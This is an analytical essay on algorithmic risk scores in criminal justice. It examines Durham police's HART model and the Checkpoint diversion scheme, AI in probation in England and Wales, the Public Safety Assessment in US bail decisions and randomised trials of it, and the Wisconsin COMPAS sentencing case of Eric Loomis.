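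Barnes said HART was "98% accurate" at avoiding the worst error, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. The figure is correct for people forecast as low risk, of whom about 2% went on to commit a serious offence. But 88% of all suspects committed no serious offence, so labelling everyone low risk would have scored 88% on the same measure. The figure also leaves out the moderate band, which was the one that made suspects eligible for Checkpoint. That band contained about 730 of the events that preceded a serious offence, compared with 108 in the low band.

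The follow-up counted arrests as offences, even when they did not lead to a conviction. Urwin looked closely at three of the 108 worst errors. Police took no further action in two of the cases, and a court acquitted the suspect in the third, so HART's predictions may have been correct for all three people.

The fairest comparison is with the officers who would otherwise have made the judgement. In late 2016 custody officers made their own forecasts for 888 cases without seeing HART's, and the two agreed 56% of the time. Officers rated nearly two-thirds of suspects moderate risk and rarely rated anyone high risk. Barnes later checked forecasts made between September 2016 and October 2017 against what happened next. According to preliminary figures in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022), HART was right 53.8% of the time and officers 52.2%.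 HART had a clearer advantage in low-risk forecasts, where it was right 78.8% of the time and officers 66.5%.

Barnes also argued that HART was more consistent than officers, who each develop different rules of thumb. That is an advantage in a police station that runs day and night with changing staff. Two suspects with the same record would get the same forecast whoever was on duty, although that forecast might be wrong.

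### Postcodes and marketing profiles

Urwin called postcodes a "good predictor for us" in an interview with Motherboard. Critics objected that postcodes can stand in for poverty or ethnicity. They can also create a feedback loop. Police concentrate on an area that the model rates as risky and make more arrests there, and those arrests become further evidence of risk for the next version of the model. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* points out that the developers themselves had described this danger in 2017.

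Durham also bought postcode profiles from the data company Experian and fed them into HART. Fair Trials lists categories such as "Asian Heritage", "Disconnected Youth" and "Low Income Workers", the last described as people with few qualifications who watched a lot of television.

According to ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements*, the developers told a parliamentary inquiry that living in a particular postcode had "no direct impact on the result", because the model combined it with all the other inputs in thousands of ways. A random forest combines every input this way, so the developers' explanation doesn't show that the postcode's effect was small. A direct test would be to change only the postcode in each old case and count how many suspects moved to another band. Urwin found a strong statistical link between postcode and forecast, but this is weak evidence against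 the tool, because people with long records may be more common in some areas.

Urwin noted that 97% of people arrested in Durham were white, so the racial bias that journalists had reported in American tools might not arise there. Such bias is harder to detect when so few of the people arrested are not white, but it would matter just as much to them. The force was removing some of the postcode data, according to Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing*.

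Explaining an individual forecast would have been difficult even without the profiles. In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018), Oswald, Grace and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, count more than 4.2 million decision points in the model. They say that the force could publish these, but that understanding them would take a huge amount of time. They propose a checklist for police forces, which includes how to notify people that an algorithm was involved and whether an expert can explain its results. They also argue that some decisions affect people so seriously that algorithms should have no influence on them.

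Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. The force said that constantly refining and refreshing the model to satisfy ethical and legal oversight took too many resources. Fair Trials, using figures it obtained under freedom of information law, says that use ended in 2021 and that HART had assessed 12,200 people, many of them more than once. Fair Trials compared HART's 53.8% accuracy to flipping a coin, but HART sorted people into three bands, so random guessing would have been right about a third of the time. The force did not release figures on how many people it prosecuted after a forecast, and Fair Trials doubts that suspects knew an algorithm had been involved.

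### What Checkpoint required and achieved

Durham Constabulary's *Application for Goldstein Award*, an entry for a policing prize, explains how Checkpoint worked. Suppose Leah, the shoplifter from the earlier example, had been caught in Durham and had scored moderate. Within about three days she would have met a "navigator", who would have asked about her drug use, housing, debts and health. A third of the 12 navigators were former offenders in recovery from drug misuse. She would then have agreed to a four-month contract with up to five conditions. It would have required her not to reoffend and to take part in restorative justice if the victim wanted it. It might also have required drug treatment, 18 to 36 hours of community work and a GPS tag. If she had completed the contract, she would not have received a conviction.

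The programme itself has good evidence behind it. *Checkpoint* (Weir, Kilili and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 521 offenders to the Checkpoint programme or a comparison group. The trial found a 10.3% reduction in the proportion who reoffended and a 30% reduction in the risk of reoffending. An earlier count by the force, covering 356 people, found that 35% of the Checkpoint group reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of the others. The trial's five authors all worked for Durham Constabulary, so an independent repeat would be valuable. A similar scheme in the West Midlands saved money and pleased victims, but its effect on reoffending was less clear.

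These results do not validate HART. The force used HART to recruit moderate-risk people, then compared those who got Checkpoint with those who did not. That comparison cannot show that people in the high or low band would have benefited less, which would be the main reason for leaving them out. To test the selection, the force would have had to offer Checkpoint to a random sample from every band. Checkpoint has continued after HART ended, and 12 other forces have adopted it, according to the Durham Police and Crime Commissioner's *PCC toasts 10th anniversary of pioneering crime diversion scheme Checkpoint* (2025).

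### Whether an offer of treatment is safe to automate

Software that refers people to treatment can still harm them, even though treatment helps. As with other forms of diversion, a mistaken refusal was more dangerous than a mistaken offer. A mistaken offer of Checkpoint would have done Leah fairly little harm, because she could have turned it down, and a navigator could have noticed that it didn't suit her.

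The 2013 figures show how often HART would have refused rehabilitation to the wrong people. Suspects who went on to commit only a less serious offence belonged in the moderate band, but HART put about a third of them in another band. Most of that third were in the high band, where they outnumbered the people who went on to commit serious offences. The weighting of errors, which favoured overestimating risk, contributed to this. Overestimating risk is cautious when deciding whom to release, but here it meant withholding a programme that seems to reduce reoffending.

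Oswald and colleagues stress that HART only informed custody officers, who kept their discretion and often had information that the model lacked, such as a suspect's record in another police area. But under Durham's eligibility rules a suspect "must score moderate", so an officer who disagreed with the forecast had no obvious way to offer Checkpoint. Custody officers could not see the forecasts in late 2016, when the trial was already recruiting moderate-risk people. For a time, the software appears to have applied the eligibility rule by itself, in which case its refusals were automated decisions.

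A safer rule would let software add people to the list for an offer but never remove them, so that an officer considered everyone it had left out. The extra work for officers is a weak objection, at least for suspects forecast as high risk. Fair Trials' figures include about 3,300 high-risk forecasts over four or five years, or roughly two a day for the whole force, and many of those suspects would have been ineligible anyway because of the offence.

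Admissions raise a different problem. Durham required either an admission or enough evidence to charge, so Leah might not have had to confess. But police interviewed suspects before the custody sergeant checked whether they were eligible. If she had admitted the theft in the hope of getting treatment and then scored high, the police would have had her admission without having to offer her treatment. A court may exclude a confession that the police obtained with a promise, but it is less likely to exclude one that a suspect made only in the hope of treatment. Her solicitor would have needed to know the score before the interview to advise her properly.

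Accepting an offer also carried risks. If Leah broke the contract, an officer could revive the prosecution. The contract lasted four months partly to leave time for this within the six-month legal limit. A daily heroin user may well relapse and steal again within four months. Leah could then have completed most of the community work and still gone to court, where the sentence for £90 of shoplifting might have been lighter than the contract. The force says that only 5.6% of the 1,667 people who had taken part by 2019 reoffended during the contract, so the risk was small for most participants.

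HART also selected people by predicting future arrests, mainly from past ones, rather than by assessing their need for treatment. The navigator asked about drugs, housing and mental health only after HART had selected someone. Risk of arrest and need for treatment can overlap. Urwin found that people in the moderate band had more previous drug offences on average than those in the high band, perhaps because many people with addictions offend often but not violently. But a first-time offender with a severe addiction might have scored low, and someone who needed no treatment might have scored moderate. Asking Leah whether she uses heroin is a better way to learn whether she needs treatment than predicting whether the police will arrest her again.

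### AI in probation in 2025 and 2026

The Probation Service in England and Wales currently uses AI only for administrative work, not to decide who gets treatment, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by the probation inspectorate. One system searches case notes by meaning, so officers can find relevant entries despite different wording or a spelling mistake. Another, the transcription program that every probation officer now has, summarised more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026 and reportedly halved the time spent on notes.

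The service's existing risk assessment, the Offender Assessment System, uses statistical scoring, and the authors do not count it as AI. Its replacement, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths, is due in 2026. It also draws on reoffending statistics and is expected to make it easier to add AI later.

The Independent Sentencing Review, commissioned by the government and published in May 2025, proposes going further. It recommends AI tools that would assess risks and needs together and determine whether someone is suitable for a community sentence, using data such as their behaviour and past compliance. That decision comes after conviction, so it would bring software close to the final sentence. The review also suggests an AI assistant that would write rehabilitation plans, connect people with housing or mental health services, and predict who is about to break their conditions.

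Assessing needs directly would avoid one of HART's weaknesses, but past compliance is a poor guide to need. Leah's missed court date might count against her suitability for treatment, even though she missed it because of the addiction that needs treating. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues also worry about the pressure to follow a score, which Dutch probation staff faced with OxRec. They add that it is unclear whether the practitioner, the service or the developer would be accountable for a harmful decision.

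## Risk scores and release before trial in the United States

Researchers have probably tested risk scores more thoroughly for release before trial than for any other intermediate decision, and most of their evidence comes from the United States. Soon after an arrest, an American judge typically either releases the person on a promise to return or demands cash bail, a sum the person must deposit with the court to get out of jail. Anyone who cannot pay stays in jail, sometimes until the case ends. Dozens of jurisdictions now give the judge a risk score before this decision.

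### How nine facts become a recommendation

The best-known score of this kind is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 past cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The developers seem to have measured how strongly each recorded fact was associated with missed hearings and new arrests, then rounded the results to whole points, according to *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). Each fact carries the same points in every case, so scoring a defendant only requires adding them up.

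Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the organisation that promotes the tool, lists every weight the tool uses. Suppose Leah had stolen the meat and razor blades in Madison, Wisconsin. Her four earlier thefts were misdemeanours, the less serious class of American crimes, and one of them led to a short jail sentence. She missed a hearing last year and has another shoplifting charge pending.

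| Leah's record | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 31 | not used | 0 | not used |
| Present charge not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour convictions, no felonies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No violent convictions | not used | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| No older missed hearing | 0 | not used | not used |
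| An earlier jail sentence | not used | 2 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

The pending charge adds three points to her new-arrest total, more than any other factor and more than her convictions and missed hearing combined, although she may be innocent of it. If the prosecutor had dropped that charge the day before her arrest, she would have had four points and a score of 3 instead of 5. The advice the judge gets about the new charge therefore depends partly on a prosecutor's earlier decision about the pending one.

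Age also affects the score. A 22-year-old with Leah's record would have nine points and the top score of 6. Four theft convictions add no more points than one, and neither Leah's heroin use nor the three months she went without it last year affects the score.

To turn the scores into a recommendation, each locality has to write its own table matching them to conditions of release, according to the promoters' web page *How the PSA Works*. For Leah's scores, one county could recommend a weekly telephone call and its neighbour could recommend $500 bail. Both would be using the PSA without statistical error, because officials in each county choose how much risk to tolerate. They ought to answer for that choice, but a defendant sees only a recommendation with a number beside it.

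The arithmetic is much easier to contest than the forecasts that Durham police used, which came from a model with more than four million decision points. The organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and require courts to print all nine results on every report. Leah's lawyer could check them in a couple of minutes. If the report lists her missed hearing as 23 months ago when it was 25, correcting the date lowers her new-arrest score from 5 to 4. The lawyer cannot show that three points are too many for a pending charge, because that is a claim about 750,000 other cases.

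It is less clear what the score means than how it is calculated. A new arrest counts even if the police only issue a citation, so Leah's 5 might mainly predict more shoplifting. Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, object that many tools lump felony and misdemeanour arrests together. They also want tools to give probabilities instead of labels such as "high risk", because mock jurors greatly overestimate the danger those labels stand for. A score of 5 out of 6 could similarly be misread as a five-in-six chance.

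### How well the scores predict

In 2021, Desmarais and colleagues reviewed studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. All are below the 0.81 in the example of ten released defendants, where half the people labelled high risk did not reoffend.

Scores for other stages of a case do about as well. Fazel and colleagues reviewed nine sentencing tools and found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Their older analysis, which pooled 68 studies from 13 countries, found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general and 0.72 for violence. Machine learning may not raise these figures much, because it does best with rich material such as text or images, and a criminal record contains only a handful of facts. Simulations comparing machine learning with older formulas have had mixed results.

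The promoters' *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) concludes that validation studies have "generally confirmed the accuracy" of such tools. That is fair if accuracy means doing better than chance. But a court that wants to detain people above some level of risk also needs to know whether a predicted risk of 30% matches the actual rate. Very few studies report this property, called calibration, and the AUC does not measure it.

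The larger difficulty is that researchers can see how defendants behave on release only if a judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, compares this with lending. A bank can check software's prediction that a borrower will default if its staff approved the loan, but it has no repayment record for a borrower they turned down. If judges jail people for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat shouted in the courtroom, released defendants with the same recorded facts are a poor guide to how the jailed ones would have behaved.

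Researchers can test a proposal to detain more people far more directly than a proposal to release more. If software would jail somebody whom a judge released, they can check how that person behaved after release, but they have no such record for somebody whom a judge jailed and the software would release.

As in Durham, arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they depend partly on where the police look. Data on missed hearings are more reliable because the court knows who turned up.

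### Software compared with judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues make the strongest case for software in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City and compared its choices with those of the judges. To deal with the missing outcomes for detained defendants, they used the fact that cases went to judges more or less at random and that some judges were much more lenient than others.

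Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because cases are assigned at random, the two groups of 100 should be alike. The researchers can have the software choose ten people to jail from the 90 whom the lenient judge released, whose behaviour is on record. They can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80 without guessing how a jailed person would have behaved.

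In the researchers' simulations, the software could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Crime mainly meant failing to appear in court. The evidence for the jailing figure is weaker because it involves releasing people whom even the most lenient judges detained. The researchers sensibly tried a range of assumptions about how those people would have behaved if released, but they had no data on their actual behavior.

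The study's findings about judges are harder to dismiss. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next most dangerous defendants after those whom lenient judges jailed. Judges also relied too heavily on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, did better than they did, probably because it copied their usual habits but not their inconsistent decisions.

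Other studies suggest that bail decisions involve less individual judgement than defenders of human discretion suppose. Dhami (2003) found that a simple rule of thumb predicted bail decisions in two British courts. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that short formulas accounted for most of what judges did in misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, but that some judges treated similar defendants very differently. If Leah's bail depends on a short formula anyway, she would be better off with a published one that applies in every courtroom.

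Even so, the New York data do not support replacing every judge with software. Rambachan reanalysed the data with fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about risk and that software would do better in the cases where they made those mistakes. Whether software should make all the decisions depended on how one weighed wrongful detention against wrongful release.

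Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who could see a software recommendation and override it. Cases were assigned to the judges almost at random. About 90% of the judges did worse with their overrides than they would have done by following the software, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% or so, perhaps six people, did better than the software.

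The successful judges seem to have used facts that the software lacked. They were less likely to release people who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which hardly predicted misconduct. Six judges are too few to support a theory, but their decisions show that "human oversight" varies widely in practice. A court that gives all its judges the same power to override the software will get mostly bad overrides and a few excellent ones.

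### What happened when judges received the scores

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision in 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases there. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Missed hearings and pretrial arrests also rose. Over time, judges returned to their old habits. Those habits had varied by place. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Stevenson's finding that, before the law, rural defendants were about eight percentage points more likely to wait for trial in jail than defendants in cities or suburbs.

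Results were more favourable in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in 2014. Judges there required money bail less often, and missed hearings and new crime did not increase, according to Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release*, which summarises a study of more than 60,000 people by the research organisation MDRC. Arnold Ventures paid for the tool, so it is not a neutral source. The county also trained its judges and changed other policies at the time, so the results do not show how much the score contributed.

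A randomised trial avoids that problem. Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court commissioners, who do the work of judges at this stage, held a short hearing for each arrested person. The commissioners and lawyers received the PSA scores and recommendation in only half of the cases, chosen at random.

The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by the statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues, found in preliminary data that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions. Some results hinted that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. The analysis also suggested that the PSA's recommendations were too severe unless a county considered missed hearings and new arrests very harmful.

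Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the interim data with a different method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. They examined 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial, and counted decisions as correct when the court demanded cash only from people who would have misbehaved without it. Decisions matched the PSA recommendation in about 70% of cases when the commissioner had not seen it and 76% when the commissioner had. About a quarter of defendants faced cash bail either way. Seeing the score slightly changed which defendants had to pay, but it did not make the decisions measurably more accurate.

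If the PSA had decided alone, it would have required cash from roughly 36% of defendants in the same data. In 195 of the 943 cases decided without the score, the commissioner released someone for whom the PSA would have required cash, so the researchers could check how those people behaved. In another 89 cases, the commissioner required cash from someone the PSA would have released, and the researchers could only calculate the best and worst possible results. Even with that uncertainty, the PSA alone would have produced clearly more false positives, while the difference in false negatives was too small to detect.

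Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether accepting some needless demands for bail for the sake of safety would justify relying on the PSA alone. They compared it with commissioners' decisions, varying the weight given to false positives (needless demands for bail) and false negatives (releases followed by a missed hearing or an arrest). For missed hearings, the commissioners did better once a false positive counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. For violent arrests, they did better even if a false positive counted only about a third as much. The study found no weighting between 1:100 and 100:1 at which the overall data showed the PSA alone to be better.

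They also gave the facts behind the PSA to Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, and told it to act as a Dane County judge. It too was harsher than the humans and produced more false positives. Much stronger models exist in 2026, so this result is weak evidence of what they would do. But they would still have only the same short list of facts, so they could not tell whether Leah's sister had come to court to take her home.

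Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score affected commissioners' decisions. Among people with Leah's new-arrest score of 5, commissioners released 58% without cash bail when they had no PSA report and 45% when they had one. Most of this difference came from more people being given bail of $500 or less. Before their cases ended, 28% of defendants in the PSA half and 27% in the other half were arrested again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings and days in jail did not change significantly either.

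The researchers offer two explanations, which they call guesses. The PSA may have sorted people badly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed hearings at similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on defendants' behavior. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but behave if they had to pay a deposit. If that is right, even a perfect score could have improved very few decisions.

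*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a larger trial in four Utah counties. Judges there made the decision from a file, without a hearing, and neither the defendant nor any lawyer could say anything. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history they chose to look up and, in half the cases, the PSA. Shares calculated from the two trials are very different.

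| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | about 64% | about 65% |
| Judge released without cash bail, no score | 75% | 18% |
| Judge released without cash bail, with score | 74% | 24% |

The PSA recommended release almost equally often in both places. Its recommendations were harsher than the commissioners' decisions in Wisconsin and far more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah, so it makes sense to compare the PSA with what a given court does without it. Even when the Utah judges knew that the PSA recommended release, they still demanded cash or ordered detention in about seven cases out of ten.

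Imai and colleagues show that whether the Utah score improved decisions depends on the values one assigns to bail, to new offences and to regret over jailing someone needlessly. The more one minds needless bail, the better the decisions with the PSA look, since they were more lenient. They also argue that risk scores measure the wrong thing. A score estimates what Leah will do if the court releases her, but the judge needs to know what difference bail would make. She may be likely to miss a hearing whether or not she has paid a deposit, in which case the deposit achieves nothing.

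Wider reviews agree that effects are small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 22 observational studies in which Viljoen and colleagues found lower rates of both incarceration and reoffending after courts introduced risk tools. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign so far that judges follow scores blindly, which offers some reassurance against Vos's fear that a busy judge will approve whatever the software produces. However, this finding comes from courts where a judge gets one score for one person, rather than a thousand finished recommendations.

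### What detention does to the rest of the case

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, give good reason to doubt that intermediate decisions matter less than the sentence, which the proposal to automate them assumes. They studied Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County, Florida, where the choice of bail judge depended largely on chance. Similar defendants could therefore have very different prospects of release, and any later difference between groups assigned to different judges must come mainly from detention rather than from the crime or the evidence.

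Release soon after arrest lowered the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mostly by reducing guilty pleas, which fell by about 11 points. The estimate applies only to people whom some judges would release and others would jail. These are the cases in which a risk score might change the decision.

Suppose Leah cannot find $500 and has spent three weeks in jail when the prosecutor offers her a sentence equal to the time she has already served. If she pleads guilty, she goes home that afternoon. If she insists on a trial, she stays in jail for another two months, even if she has a decent defence. An innocent person in her position faces the same choice. If Leah takes the plea, the judge who later sentences her has almost nothing left to decide, because the bail decision has already settled both the conviction and the punishment.

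Detention also made people less likely to have a formal job in later years. It prevented some missed hearings and some offences before trial, but it increased offending afterwards, and the researchers found no net effect on future crime. They could not tell from the data whether lost work, contact with other prisoners or the conviction itself caused the later increase.

The New York simulation, which compares software with judges, assumes that a jailed defendant cannot miss a hearing, so it counts detention as a success if she would have missed one. It does not count any guilty plea that the detention may have caused. Counting those pleas would give every false positive more weight, which would move a court closer to the weightings at which Ben-Michael and colleagues found human decisions clearly better than the PSA.

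### Release, detention and advice

The evidence favours automated release most for minor charges. In Utah, judges who had no PSA score demanded cash bail from some people whom the PSA would have released, and 14.0% of these people were rearrested within two years. The rate was 17.4% among people whom the judges released against the PSA's recommendation. The judges seem to have been wrong to distrust the first group, although some of its members spent time in jail, where they had less chance to offend.

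Kentucky has tried something close to this. From 2017, court staff across the state could release people with low or moderate scores on minor non-violent charges under standing rules, without a judge considering the case. The economist Alex Albright found that the programme made missed hearings somewhat more common but had no detectable effect on rearrests. A missed hearing takes up court time and may lead to a warrant, but the court can correct the mistake the next day. The argument for release without a judge is much weaker for charges involving violence, because the PSA has no field for a threat against a particular person and nobody can undo an attack. As with diversion in Durham, the rule should only add to the people released, and a judge should decide every other case.

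No study here supports automated detention, and the figures for violent arrests show why. About 5% of defendants in Dane County were arrested for violence before trial, or 50 in every 1,000. A tool that flagged 30 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950 would have an AUC of 0.70, which is good by the standards of published tools. A court that jailed everyone flagged would detain 190 people who would not have been arrested for violence and 30 who would have been, a ratio of more than six to one.

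The Supreme Court upheld detention for dangerousness in *United States v Salerno* (1987), but the federal law gave the defendant a hearing, a lawyer and the right to call witnesses, and required clear and convincing evidence. Detention based on a score that nobody had examined would fall far short of those protections. Detention is also an odd response to much of what the PSA predicts. Policy Research Associates' *Findings Scoping Study Pretrial Risk Assessment Practices* found that risk assessment tools work as well for people with mental illness or addiction as for others, and concluded that judges should treat such conditions as a reason to connect defendants with support, not to restrict them. Leah's score of 4 for missed hearings might be a good reason to offer her treatment and a lift to court.

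The trials support the modest claim that advisory scores move some judges' decisions towards the recommendation. In Dane County, they did so without measurable harm or benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that it would be best to show commissioners the PSA only in a few cases with very high scores, which would improve accuracy by about one percentage point. A court that wants more from the tool would first have to measure how its own judges decide, since advice that would free people in Utah would have led to more bail in Madison.

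## Risk scores at sentencing in Wisconsin and Virginia

In much of the United States, judges read a risk score before passing the final sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 states that used such scores at sentencing and at least seven more where some counties did.

Unlike a bail judge, a sentencing judge also has to decide what punishment a person deserves for a past crime, which no prediction can determine.

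### How COMPAS reached the sentencing of Eric Loomis

The leading American case on these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with recklessly endangering safety, fleeing a traffic officer, driving a car without its owner's consent and two firearms offences. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing and to driving without consent, which together carried up to 17 and a half years.

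The prosecutor dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets a judge consider them and pass a longer sentence within that maximum. The trial judge, Scott Horne, did not believe Loomis's account and treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor.

Horne also had a background report on Loomis with a COMPAS assessment attached. Northpointe, a company now called Equivant, designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help prison and probation staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The tool uses the person's criminal file and an interview to rate the risks of misconduct before trial, any reoffending and violent reoffending, and shows each as a bar on a scale of one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

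The report carried a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, which he said suggested an "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed consecutive sentences of four years for fleeing and seven for the car. Loomis was to spend six of the 11 years in prison and the rest under supervision.

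Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with, or even whether it came from Wisconsin. Judge Horne replied that he had used the score only to corroborate his own view and would have passed the same sentence without it.

### Three arguments and a conditional approval

Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process in three ways, the first of which concerned accuracy. A Wisconsin defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and so may check the background report. Loomis said he could not check the score because Northpointe treated its calculation as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could at least check the answers used to calculate it. The assessment listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier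 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He had also seen the same document as the judge and could argue that it was wrong.

He argued next that COMPAS had scored him as a member of a group. The corrections department's own manual gives the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision, who will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score might breach due process, but it held that a score considered alongside other facts gives a judge a fuller picture of the individual. It expected judges to disregard scores that didn't fit the defendant. The department predicts that its staff will disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

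Loomis's last argument was that COMPAS used his gender. He believed it counted being male as a risk, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court did not settle this dispute, because it held that taking gender into account makes the prediction more accurate, given that men reoffend more often on average. It added that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his gender. He had not argued that the software violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so that question stayed open.

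The justices unanimously upheld the sentence in July 2016 but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor when a judge considers whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Within those limits, judges may use the score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether supervision would work, and set conditions such as drug testing.

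These limits are hard to apply together. If a judge decides that an offender can't safely live in the community, the usual result is prison, so a score allowed to inform the first decision will also influence the second. Horne had named the score among his reasons for ruling out probation. The Supreme Court concluded that he gave it "little or no weight", partly because he later said so himself. He may well have been right, since the record and the read-in charges were serious enough without it. But a judge defending his own sentence is a weak source on what influenced it, and nobody could test his account by repeating the hearing without the score.

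Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. She cited a dictionary to distinguish the two terms, but a judge who relied on a score and one who only considered it can give identical reasons.

### Contesting a secret score

A defendant who cannot see the formula can effectively challenge only the inputs. If one of Loomis's 12 arrests had been another man's, he could have asked the department to correct the number and run the software again, but he could not have argued that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight, or that it counted the same misconduct once as an arrest and again as a return to custody. An expert could test the weights in a published formula, such as the Public Safety Assessment's, on local cases and testify about the result.

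At trial, Loomis could also have demanded proof that the method was scientifically sound. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, so the state Supreme Court declined to consider whether COMPAS would have passed that test. Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS in 2012 and had not yet completed a study of how well it worked on the state's offenders.

The judges knew little more than the defendant about how COMPAS worked. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers about this and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining the tool, but the court refused it without giving reasons, even though, she wrote, the court "needed all the help it could get". She would have required every sentencing judge who considers such a tool to discuss its strengths and weaknesses on the record.

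The commercial argument for secrecy is that if a company must publish its formula, competitors may copy it, and the company might then spend less on improving it. Moore and colleagues reply that such secrecy is acceptable for software that recommends films, but not for software that helps decide whether someone keeps their liberty. They want a description of the method that judges and defendants can follow, an explanation of why the developers chose those factors and weights, and independent tests, but they do not insist on publishing the source code. A state can require all three when it buys the software.

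Wisconsin could probably have used a public formula without losing accuracy, which makes the secrecy of COMPAS harder to defend. Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS did. Stevenson and Doleac cite researchers who matched it with only two facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it resembles a simple weighted sum.

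What the court required instead was a written warning in every report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning must tell the judge that:

- the developer has kept the weighting of factors secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals;
- some studies question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, has had no completed validation in Wisconsin and needs constant monitoring;
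- its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to decide on bail in 50 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The warnings changed how likely participants thought reoffending was and how confident they felt, but not whether they granted bail. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying who would reoffend. Putting the warnings in plainer language and adding that machine predictions have low accuracy made essentially no difference.

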